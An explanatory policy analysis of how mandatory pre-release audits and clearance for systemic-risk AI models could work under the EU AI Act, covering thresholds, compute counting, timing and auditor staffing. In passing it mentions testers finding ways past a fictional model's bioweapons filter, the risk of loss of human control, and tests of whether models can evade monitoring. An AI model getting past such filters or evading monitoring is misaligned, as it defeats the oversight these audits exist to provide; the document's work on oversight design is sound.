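# Mandatory pre-deployment audits for systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act

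## What EU law requires today and what audit clearance would add

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of other products. Companies that offer the most capable of these models in the EU must test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Each company still decides for itself when its model is safe enough to release, without needing approval from an authority or an outside auditor. A mandatory audit with clearance would make outside approval a condition of release.

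The terms come from *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into their own products. A systemic risk is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through everything built on them. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A general-purpose model that carries such risks is a systemic-risk model. Models usually fall into this category because their training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the threshold in Article 51, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reprints with its recitals.

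The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can include supplying a model only as part of another product, and even using a model internally, if the process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The AI Office, which supervises these providers, is part of the Commission. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so a clearance from the Office would legally be a Commission decision.

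### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of systemic-risk models, starting with notifying the Commission that the model exists. The main duties are in Article 55. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from development to use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

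These duties are broad, but providers have considerable freedom in how to meet them. Under recital 114 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law), a provider may test internally or bring in independent testers, as appropriate. The Decoder concluded in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* that the Act does not provide for external audits. A provider can comply with Article 55 without showing its unreleased model to anyone outside the company.

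### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

The Commission offers providers the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), published on 10 July 2025, as a guide to what these general duties mean in practice. It sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it manages systemic risk and what level of risk it will accept. Before release, it identifies and analyses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable with a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The signatory may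 proceed only if the risks are acceptable, which it judges itself using criteria it wrote.

The Code is much more specific than the Act in places. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. These periods start when the signatory learns that its model played a part. Signatories must also specify which attackers their security is meant to withstand. These must include outsiders comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the company.

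The signatory reports on its risk work to the AI Office in the Model Report. The report must describe the model and its versions, explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each; an account of the safeguards and their limitations; and any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers. This would be an excellent starting point for an auditor, because the company has already written down its argument and the circumstances that would invalidate it.

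The Model Report would come too late to serve as an application for approval. A signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, and may do so the same day. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may provide the full report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The framework comes a little earlier, because the signatory must settle it at least two weeks before release and hand it over within five business days of doing so. The signatory does not have to wait for a reply to either document before releasing the model.

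Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that about 26 companies signed in the first round. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) still listed it as a non-signatory a year later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either.

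Providers can legally decline to sign the Code. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition, a provider that does not follow the Code or a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 has the same rule for the systemic-risk duties. A company in Meta's position must therefore show that its testing, risk management, incident reporting and security are good enough, without a template the Commission has already accepted. It also forgoes the legal certainty that signatories have, according to Reuters in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025).

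That certainty has limits. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But Samwald and colleagues state on their first page of text that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It also does not give a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a recognised standard meets the law until someone shows otherwise. The AI Office may therefore still find against a signatory that follows every measure in the Code.

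### Evaluation, audit, conformity assessment and clearance

People use these terms loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. Tarn is a fictional company in Toulouse that has signed the Code. It is about to release Tarn 2, a systemic-risk model that can browse the web and run code, through a chat app and a paid interface for developers. Tarn has added a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

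An evaluation, whoever runs it, measures something about a model or its safeguards and produces a result. Tarn's staff run one when they switch the filter off, give the model two hundred laboratory-planning problems and count how many it solves, which might be 140. A university team also runs one when it spends a week trying to write prompts that get past the filter and finds, say, eleven ways to do it.

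An audit begins with a claim and criteria for judging it. Tarn claims that the filter keeps the biological risk of Tarn 2 acceptable. Independent auditors would want evidence the public never sees, such as the model without its filter, the logs of evaluations that went badly, and interviews with the people who designed the tests. They might well run their own evaluations. They would also check routine details that can matter a lot, such as whether the version Tarn tested in March is the one it means to release in May. They must then give a reasoned conclusion about Tarn's claim and state how much confidence that conclusion deserves.

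Under the Act, a conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk AI *system* meets the requirements for such systems, which are applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment or biometric identification. It does not apply to Tarn 2, which is a model. Suppose Tarn also builds a product on Tarn 2 that identifies people by their faces. Once the high-risk rules apply, that product will need a conformity assessment, and biometric products are the only group on the Act's list of sensitive uses for which an outside body may have to do it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes the AI Office responsible for these outside assessments where one company provides both the model and the system. The Commission must pass the work to notified bodies, the assessment organisations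 designated under the Act, and the company pays them. EU law therefore provides for an outside check of the face-identification product before it goes on the market, under the same office that supervises Tarn 2, but no such check of Tarn 2 itself.

Clearance is a decision that a model may go on the market, and current EU law provides for no such decision. An authority would read the audit and decide whether Tarn 2 may be released in this version, with web browsing, code execution and this particular filter. The audit alone would not settle the answer. The auditors may report that the filter works but that they had too little time with the unfiltered model, and the authority would then have to choose between letting Tarn go ahead, attaching conditions and making it wait. Today Tarn makes that choice alone, and it can finish its Model Report, give the AI Office access and release Tarn 2 all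 on the same day.

### The testing clause in the first draft

The first draft of the Code called for more outside scrutiny than the final version. The Commission released that draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024)). Under its Sub-Measure 17.1, which The Decoder quoted in full, signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third-party evaluators. The testing was meant to make the assessment of risks and safeguards more accurate and to give assurance to people outside the company. The testers might also review evidence that the provider had collected, which is part of an auditor's job.

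The Decoder questioned who had the expertise to test the most complex models, and whether the AI Office did. It also raised the concern that outside experts would learn a great deal about the technology of the companies they tested and would have to keep it confidential. Both doubts apply equally to a mandatory audit.

The final Code still requires outside evaluators, but with two exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring a signatory to use them unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the signatory cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. A signatory that used none has to justify this in its Model Report. This is clearly weaker than the November 2024 draft, but the draft gave evaluators no say over release either. It set no result that a model had to reach, and nobody could have refused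 a model that did badly. Clearance would therefore be a new step even compared with the draft.

### Dates, and the amendments of July 2026

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). If Tarn had released an earlier model in the spring of 2025, that model would still be in its grace period at the end of 2026, while Tarn 2 would have to meet all the duties from the day of its release. The AI Office spent the first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission still describes these as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve (European Commission,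 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

The amending regulation took effect a week before enforcement began. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the three dates for models, and it added no audit or approval step for systemic-risk models.

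The European Union's amendments did change the standing of the Code. The Decoder had pointed out in 2024 that the Commission could make the Code binding across the EU through an implementing act, which fills in the details of an existing law, and that outside testing might then become compulsory without a new vote in Parliament. The amendments removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It could still lay down common rules if it found the Code inadequate, but those rules would have to implement Article 55, which does not require clearance. Requiring every provider to get clearance would almost certainly mean that Parliament and the member states had to amend the Act again.

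### What a clearance regime would have to settle

A mandatory audit would raise several questions, roughly in the order Tarn would face them. While Tarn 2 is still in training, Tarn needs to know whether the duty applies and whether it begins on notification, at the end of training, or once there is a release date. Next, someone has to choose the auditor, vouch for its competence and pay it. If Tarn does all three, the auditor will have little independence. Lawmakers would then have to decide what the auditors may see, how long they have and what they judge the model against. The auditors' report goes to whoever decides on clearance. Lawmakers would have to name that body, set the standard Tarn 2 must meet, and say what happens if the evidence is incomplete or the deadline passes without a decision.

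Lawmakers would also have to plan for the months or years after release, when attackers will find new tricks and Tarn will add new tools to Tarn 2. They would need to set dates for later audits, list the events that bring an audit forward, and define how large an update must be to void the earlier conclusion. The AI Office would need a response to a provider that releases a model without clearance or hides evidence from its auditors. Lawmakers might prefer to argue first about whether Tarn should have to hold Tarn 2 back until the audit is done or could release it while the auditors are still at work, but the answer depends partly on how much time and money all of this would take.

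## Which models need an audit and when the duty starts

An audit law could cover every model that the AI Act classifies as a systemic-risk model. Tarn already has to work out whether Tarn 2 belongs to that class, usually before training begins, and must tell the Commission if it does. But training compute determines most classifications, and it is now a poorer guide to a model's abilities than when lawmakers chose the threshold. The class also leaves out some specialised models and many models that companies use but never sell.

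### Classification under Articles 51 and 52

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will.

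That day can come before training begins. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is under, the provider must keep tracking its compute use during training and after release, because later training may push the model over the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains the method behind it. Tarn might therefore notify the Commission many months before there is a model to audit, which would leave time to find auditors.

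Tarn could argue in its notification that Tarn 2 exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on Tarn, which would submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission compares these with the most advanced models at the time. As those models improve, a provider whose model is only slightly over the threshold should find it easier to get the model out of the class. The systemic-risk duties continue until the day the Commission informs Tarn that it accepts the arguments, and Tarn must notify again if the facts later change substantially. An audit duty would also need to continue while the Commission decides, or a provider could delay its audit by filing a weak rebuttal.

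Readings differ on whether good safeguards can take a model out of the class. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that Article 51 requires a model to pose an actual systemic risk as well as have advanced capabilities, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might fall outside. The European Commission rejects safeguards as grounds for exclusion because the provider still has to keep assessing and reducing the underlying risk. For an audit law, the Commission's reading is clearly better. Otherwise Tarn could escape the audit by asserting that its filter works, which is the claim the auditors are supposed to check.

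The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports enforcement. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman reprints, gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If a provider crossed the compute line and failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model, apply the duties from the day it crossed, and impose a fine.

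A model may already have millions of users when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, which is too late for a pre-release audit. The law would have to set a deadline for the provider's first audit and specify whether the model could stay available in the meantime.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and maintain an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders often estimate the compute used to train well-known models, but these estimates do not show that the Commission has classified or designated a model as posing systemic risk.

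### Counting the training compute

The compute count covers much more than the main training run. Recital 111 includes all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any used directly to update its parameters. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. If a provider generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible.

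When adding up a model's training compute, providers may leave out evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments that informed only the researchers. They may also leave out the training of separate reward models, and of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. This last exclusion matters because a small model can learn a good deal from a large one, through a technique called distillation, without the large model's training compute counting toward its total.

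For many language models the Commission accepts a simple approximation, which it takes from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out above the line:

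6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

A model with 30 billion parameters is well below it, even with 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴

The approximation works only for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The full parameter count gives 9 × 10²⁵, nine times the threshold. Counting only the active parameters gives 4.5 × 10²⁴, which is less than half the threshold and much closer to the computation actually used in training.

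The token count should include every pass over the training data. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. The approximation also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For example, the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model might use the 200-billion-parameter one to generate 20 trillion tokens, then include the best two trillion in its training set. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10²⁴ operations. That brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which puts the smaller model above the threshold. If the developer had made all of the synthetic data public, it could have excluded the compute used to generate it and stayed below.

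Providers can instead calculate training compute from hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. In its A100 example, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At those values, 95 days of training comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At one-third utilisation, it would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold.

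The Commission allows estimates of training compute to be off by 30% either way. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure is 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. An audit law could require a closer calculation from any provider whose estimate is within 30% of the threshold.

### Compute as a trigger

Compute is useful as a criterion because a provider can estimate it before the model exists, and the AI Office can check the estimate against hardware records. However, it is only loosely linked to capability. GPT-5, for example, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported by Transformer.

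Kaplan said in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two states' laws on frontier AI, both set their threshold at 10²⁶. A Claude model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be at eight times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but still below the states' threshold. A state audit requirement that applied only above 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. The EU's lower threshold should catch more of them, although Kaplan gave no minimum, so some may be under 10²⁵ as well.

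Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to pace the industry by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. According to IT之家, Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss scores are hard to compare because they also depend on how each company splits text into tokens and what data it uses. Replacing compute with loss would be a step backwards for an audit law, because training compute at least includes reinforcement learning and pre-training loss does not.

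### Capability, reach and provider

Kaplan prefers benchmarks run after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A capability trigger fits the purpose of an audit much better, because it would cover a model that is cheap to train but can plan a cyberattack, and would exclude an expensive but mediocre one. However, someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether it needs an audit, and if the provider runs the tests, it has a reason to get a low score. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Article 51 already lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, but the Commission could not use that power to create the audit duty.

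Hacker and colleagues object to the idea that only the most advanced models can create systemic risk. They point out that older models can also help with cyberattacks or discriminate on a large scale. An old model may even lose its systemic-risk classification because competitors have released better ones, although neither the model nor its use has changed. They contrast this with the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar user threshold for AI models would suit risks such as mass manipulation or discrimination. It would be much less useful for biological weapons, where one user can be enough. It would also usually take effect too late, since a new model has no users before release. The exception is when a company like OpenAI puts a new model into a chatbot people already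 use, because the likely audience is known in advance.

A law could also base the duty on the company. Hacker and colleagues mention provider size as one possible limit on who has to comply. Once a provider had one systemic-risk model, the law could require it to screen all its later general-purpose models, whatever their compute. This would cover an efficient new Claude model, because Anthropic would already be subject to the rule, but not an unknown start-up whose first model is both cheap to train and dangerous.

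The best design would probably combine these triggers. A model would get a short capability screen from someone independent of the provider if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or if the provider already had a systemic-risk model. It would need a full audit if the screen found dangerous abilities or could not rule them out. The Commission could still designate models that both triggers missed. Relying on one threshold would cost less, but it would waste some audits on harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

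### ESM3 and specialised biological models

None of this helps if a dangerous model does not legally count as general-purpose. ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, the models fill in the rest, which makes them useful for designing medicines. The smallest is free to download, while the larger ones are available only through an interface with safety filters.

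In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these ratings as subjective and did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools add little real-world risk. Their legal argument does not depend on settling that dispute, because it concerns whether anyone has to assess the risk at all.

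The AI Act probably doesn't currently require an audit of ESM3. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces proteins instead. The guidelines also list models built only to simulate physical systems as out of scope. Annex XIII does name biological sequences as a type of input and output that can count towards designation as a systemic-risk model, but the Commission can apply that criterion only to general-purpose models.

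Compute may be a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, but the approximation above gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The larger figure more likely belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the downloadable model is also below the 10²³ line.

The exclusion is not absolute, because the guidelines are not binding and allow for exceptional cases in which a model is general-purpose without meeting their criteria. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to designate ESM3, and preferably revise its guidelines as well. Parliament and the member states could also amend the Act to cover hazardous specialised models even if they are not general-purpose. For a mandatory audit, amending the Act would be safer, because a company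 should not have to guess whether its protein model counts as general-purpose to know whether it may release the model.

### Before release: training and internal use

An audit rule must also specify when the duty begins. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

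These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the early duties. The European Commission may want notification before training is complete, and it counts the large pre-training run as the start of a lifecycle during which the provider must keep assessing risk. Its transitional advice refers to companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. This wording suggests that the rules could be reconciled by requiring a company that plans a release to start early and letting a company with no such plan rely on the exclusions. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

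An audit at the end of training would come before anyone relied on the model, but it is hard to say when training ends. Tarn might finish pre-training in January, spend three months on reinforcement learning and still be changing the biological filter in May. In January, auditors could test for dangerous abilities and check security against theft, but they could not yet judge the filter. Lawmakers would also have to narrow Article 2(8) to require an audit this early.

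Suppose Tarn uses Tarn 2 only internally. Some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, but not all. Screening job applicants in Toulouse would almost certainly count, because it affects people's rights. Using Tarn 2 to help design Tarn 3 might not, because customers get nothing from that work until Tarn 3 exists.

An audit at release could reach a company's strongest model only after the company had used it for months to help build the next one. During those months, someone could steal the model, or it could cause damage inside the company's own systems. This delay matters a great deal now that AI development is speeding up. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)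 reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Discussing the same review, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone left room to argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but that the internal models ruled this out.

Kaplan's proposals include outside auditors working inside the companies and a delay before a new frontier model helps to develop its successor. A law could use that delay to start the audit duty, requiring at least a check of the model's dangerous abilities, security and permissions on company systems before its first substantial use in AI research. This would slow research, so a short check makes more sense than a full clearance. Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because the EU has little power over an American company that uses a model only in California.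 The EU could still require records of earlier internal use when the company applies to release that model in the EU, which would at least discourage careless use.

### Partner release, general release and open weights

Under current law, even a limited release places a model on the market. Tarn would do so by giving three European banks access to Tarn 2 for a commercial pilot. The European Commission also counts the model as placed on the EU market if Tarn supplies it to an American software company that builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. In that case, Tarn remains the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU.

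A clearance rule that used the same definition would require a finished audit before the first bank logged in. This rule would be simple, but it would remove a useful source of evidence. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once other companies start working with it. Lawmakers could allow provisional clearance for a pilot with named partners, a cap on users, full logging and a fixed end date. Tarn would still need full clearance for general release, and the auditors could examine what happened at the banks. The law should also state that giving auditors access does not count as placing the model on the market. Otherwise, Tarn would need clearance before the audit could begin.

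If a model stays on the provider's servers, the audit duty can sensibly start as late as general release, because Tarn can still change the filter, restrict access or switch the model off if something goes wrong. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. According to Recital 112, measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after an open-source release. An open licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model from the Act's duties. Most people who modify such a model do not become its provider, because the Commission's indicative threshold for that is using a third of the original training compute. Tarn should therefore need a separate clearance before publishing the weights of Tarn 2, even if the chat app already has one, and the auditors should test the model on the assumption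 that someone will remove the filter.

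## Who performs the audit and who pays

Lawmakers could have a model such as Tarn 2 audited by AI Office officials, outside experts appointed by the Commission, accredited private firms, or bodies modelled on the notified bodies that check products such as medical devices. All four would recruit from the same small group of people who know how to test frontier models, so they differ less in expertise than in who chooses them and who pays them. The most workable arrangement is probably for the AI Office to accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and pay them out of providers' fees, while its own staff check the work.

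### The AI Office's own staff

*Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) already lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do so when a provider's documents leave questions open or the scientific panel issues a qualified alert (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These evaluations are occasional, and routine audits before every release would need quicker consultation with the Board. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and plans its next meeting for early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

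Officials would have better access than any other auditor. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' work. Tarn would then not learn which prompts got past its filter during the test, so it could not quietly block only those.

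Officials take no money from Tarn, but they work for a political institution. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. An official who wants to fail an American model during a trade dispute may come under pressure from superiors. Some officials also come from the industry. The unit's head of AI safety used to work for Google, and a former member had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. That experience is valuable, but such people should not audit their old employers for a while.

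The main obstacle is too few staff. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though tportal reports 37 and the Commission says over 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That unit and a second one, which handles regulation and compliance, together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts during 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). AP reports that an increase of 38 is already under way. The policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

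A rough calculation shows how much work a mandatory audit would add. Suppose the Office had to carry out 25 audits a year, each taking five people six weeks:

25 audits × 5 people × 6 weeks = 750 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks per person, that is about 17 full-time staff, or almost half of the 36-person unit, before any repeat audits. The unit's staff already have to read Model Reports and follow up on incidents. Six weeks is also a low estimate, since the Code of Practice suggests at least four weeks for most model evaluations, and an audit also involves interviews and security checks. If each audit took eight people ten weeks, the 25 audits would need about 45 staff.

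The average also understates the need for auditors in busy periods. If six companies wanted to release models in the same month, the Office would need 30 auditors at once, including six who understand biological weapons, and might have little for them to do the next month.

Money alone may not fix this quickly. The Office has attracted some strong researchers, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But the evaluation unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and AI companies pay salaries that public institutions can hardly match, tportal reports. A law that relied entirely on officials for audits would probably create a queue that companies would blame for late releases.

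### Experts appointed by the Commission

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation, which it adopted on 20 July 2026, set the rules. Normally the Commission publishes a call with selection criteria. It may turn the results into a standing list and choose experts from it without another selection procedure. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use an ordinary procurement procedure. The standing list would be the most useful option for audits before release, because a new tender for each model could take longer than the audit.

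When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator, and contracts with the audited company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and must remain independent throughout the appointment. Before appointing anyone, the Commission must check that the expert has, or can use, proper security arrangements for confidential material.

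The regulation only requires the Commission to take these contracts into account, so a recent one does not automatically disqualify anyone. Suppose a researcher in Leuven tested a model for Google in March, and the Commission wants the same person to examine Tarn 2 in November. The Commission must consider the Google contract even though Google is Tarn's competitor, but it may decide that the contract is harmless. If the contract had ended 15 months earlier, the Commission could still consider it, because 12 months is only the minimum.

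A flat ban on auditors who take money from AI companies would be clearer, but it would rule out many of the people with relevant experience. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations that assess AI models are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

Tarn could object to an expert by sending the Commission reasoned observations, but it could not veto the expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the person does not meet the legal criteria. It may also dismiss the expert if new circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence, or if they stop protecting confidential information properly.

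Article 3 sets no deadline for objections. A company waiting for clearance has little reason to delay, but a company facing an audit after an accident might object to one expert after another. An audit law should give providers a short period to object, perhaps five working days, and let the audit continue while the Commission considers the objection.

Appointed experts would be good at narrow, difficult questions, such as whether Tarn 2 gives a trained virologist any real help, but they could not handle every audit. The scientific panel has 60 members, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If each gave two weeks a year to audits, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, enough for four audits of the size assumed above. A member who helped issue a qualified alert about a model should also not audit that model.

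### Evaluators that providers hire under the Code

Private evaluators already do some of this work, mostly for the companies whose models they test. Under Appendix 3.5 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and proper information security. Those who need access to trade secrets must agree to protect them. To count as independent, evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

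The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The signatory makes this comparison itself, and must foresee no materially different way in which the harm could happen. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, and the signatory must know it well.

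The second exemption applies when a signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. For example, if Tarn advertised for four weeks and found that every suitable team was busy with OpenAI, it could release Tarn 2 without an outside test.

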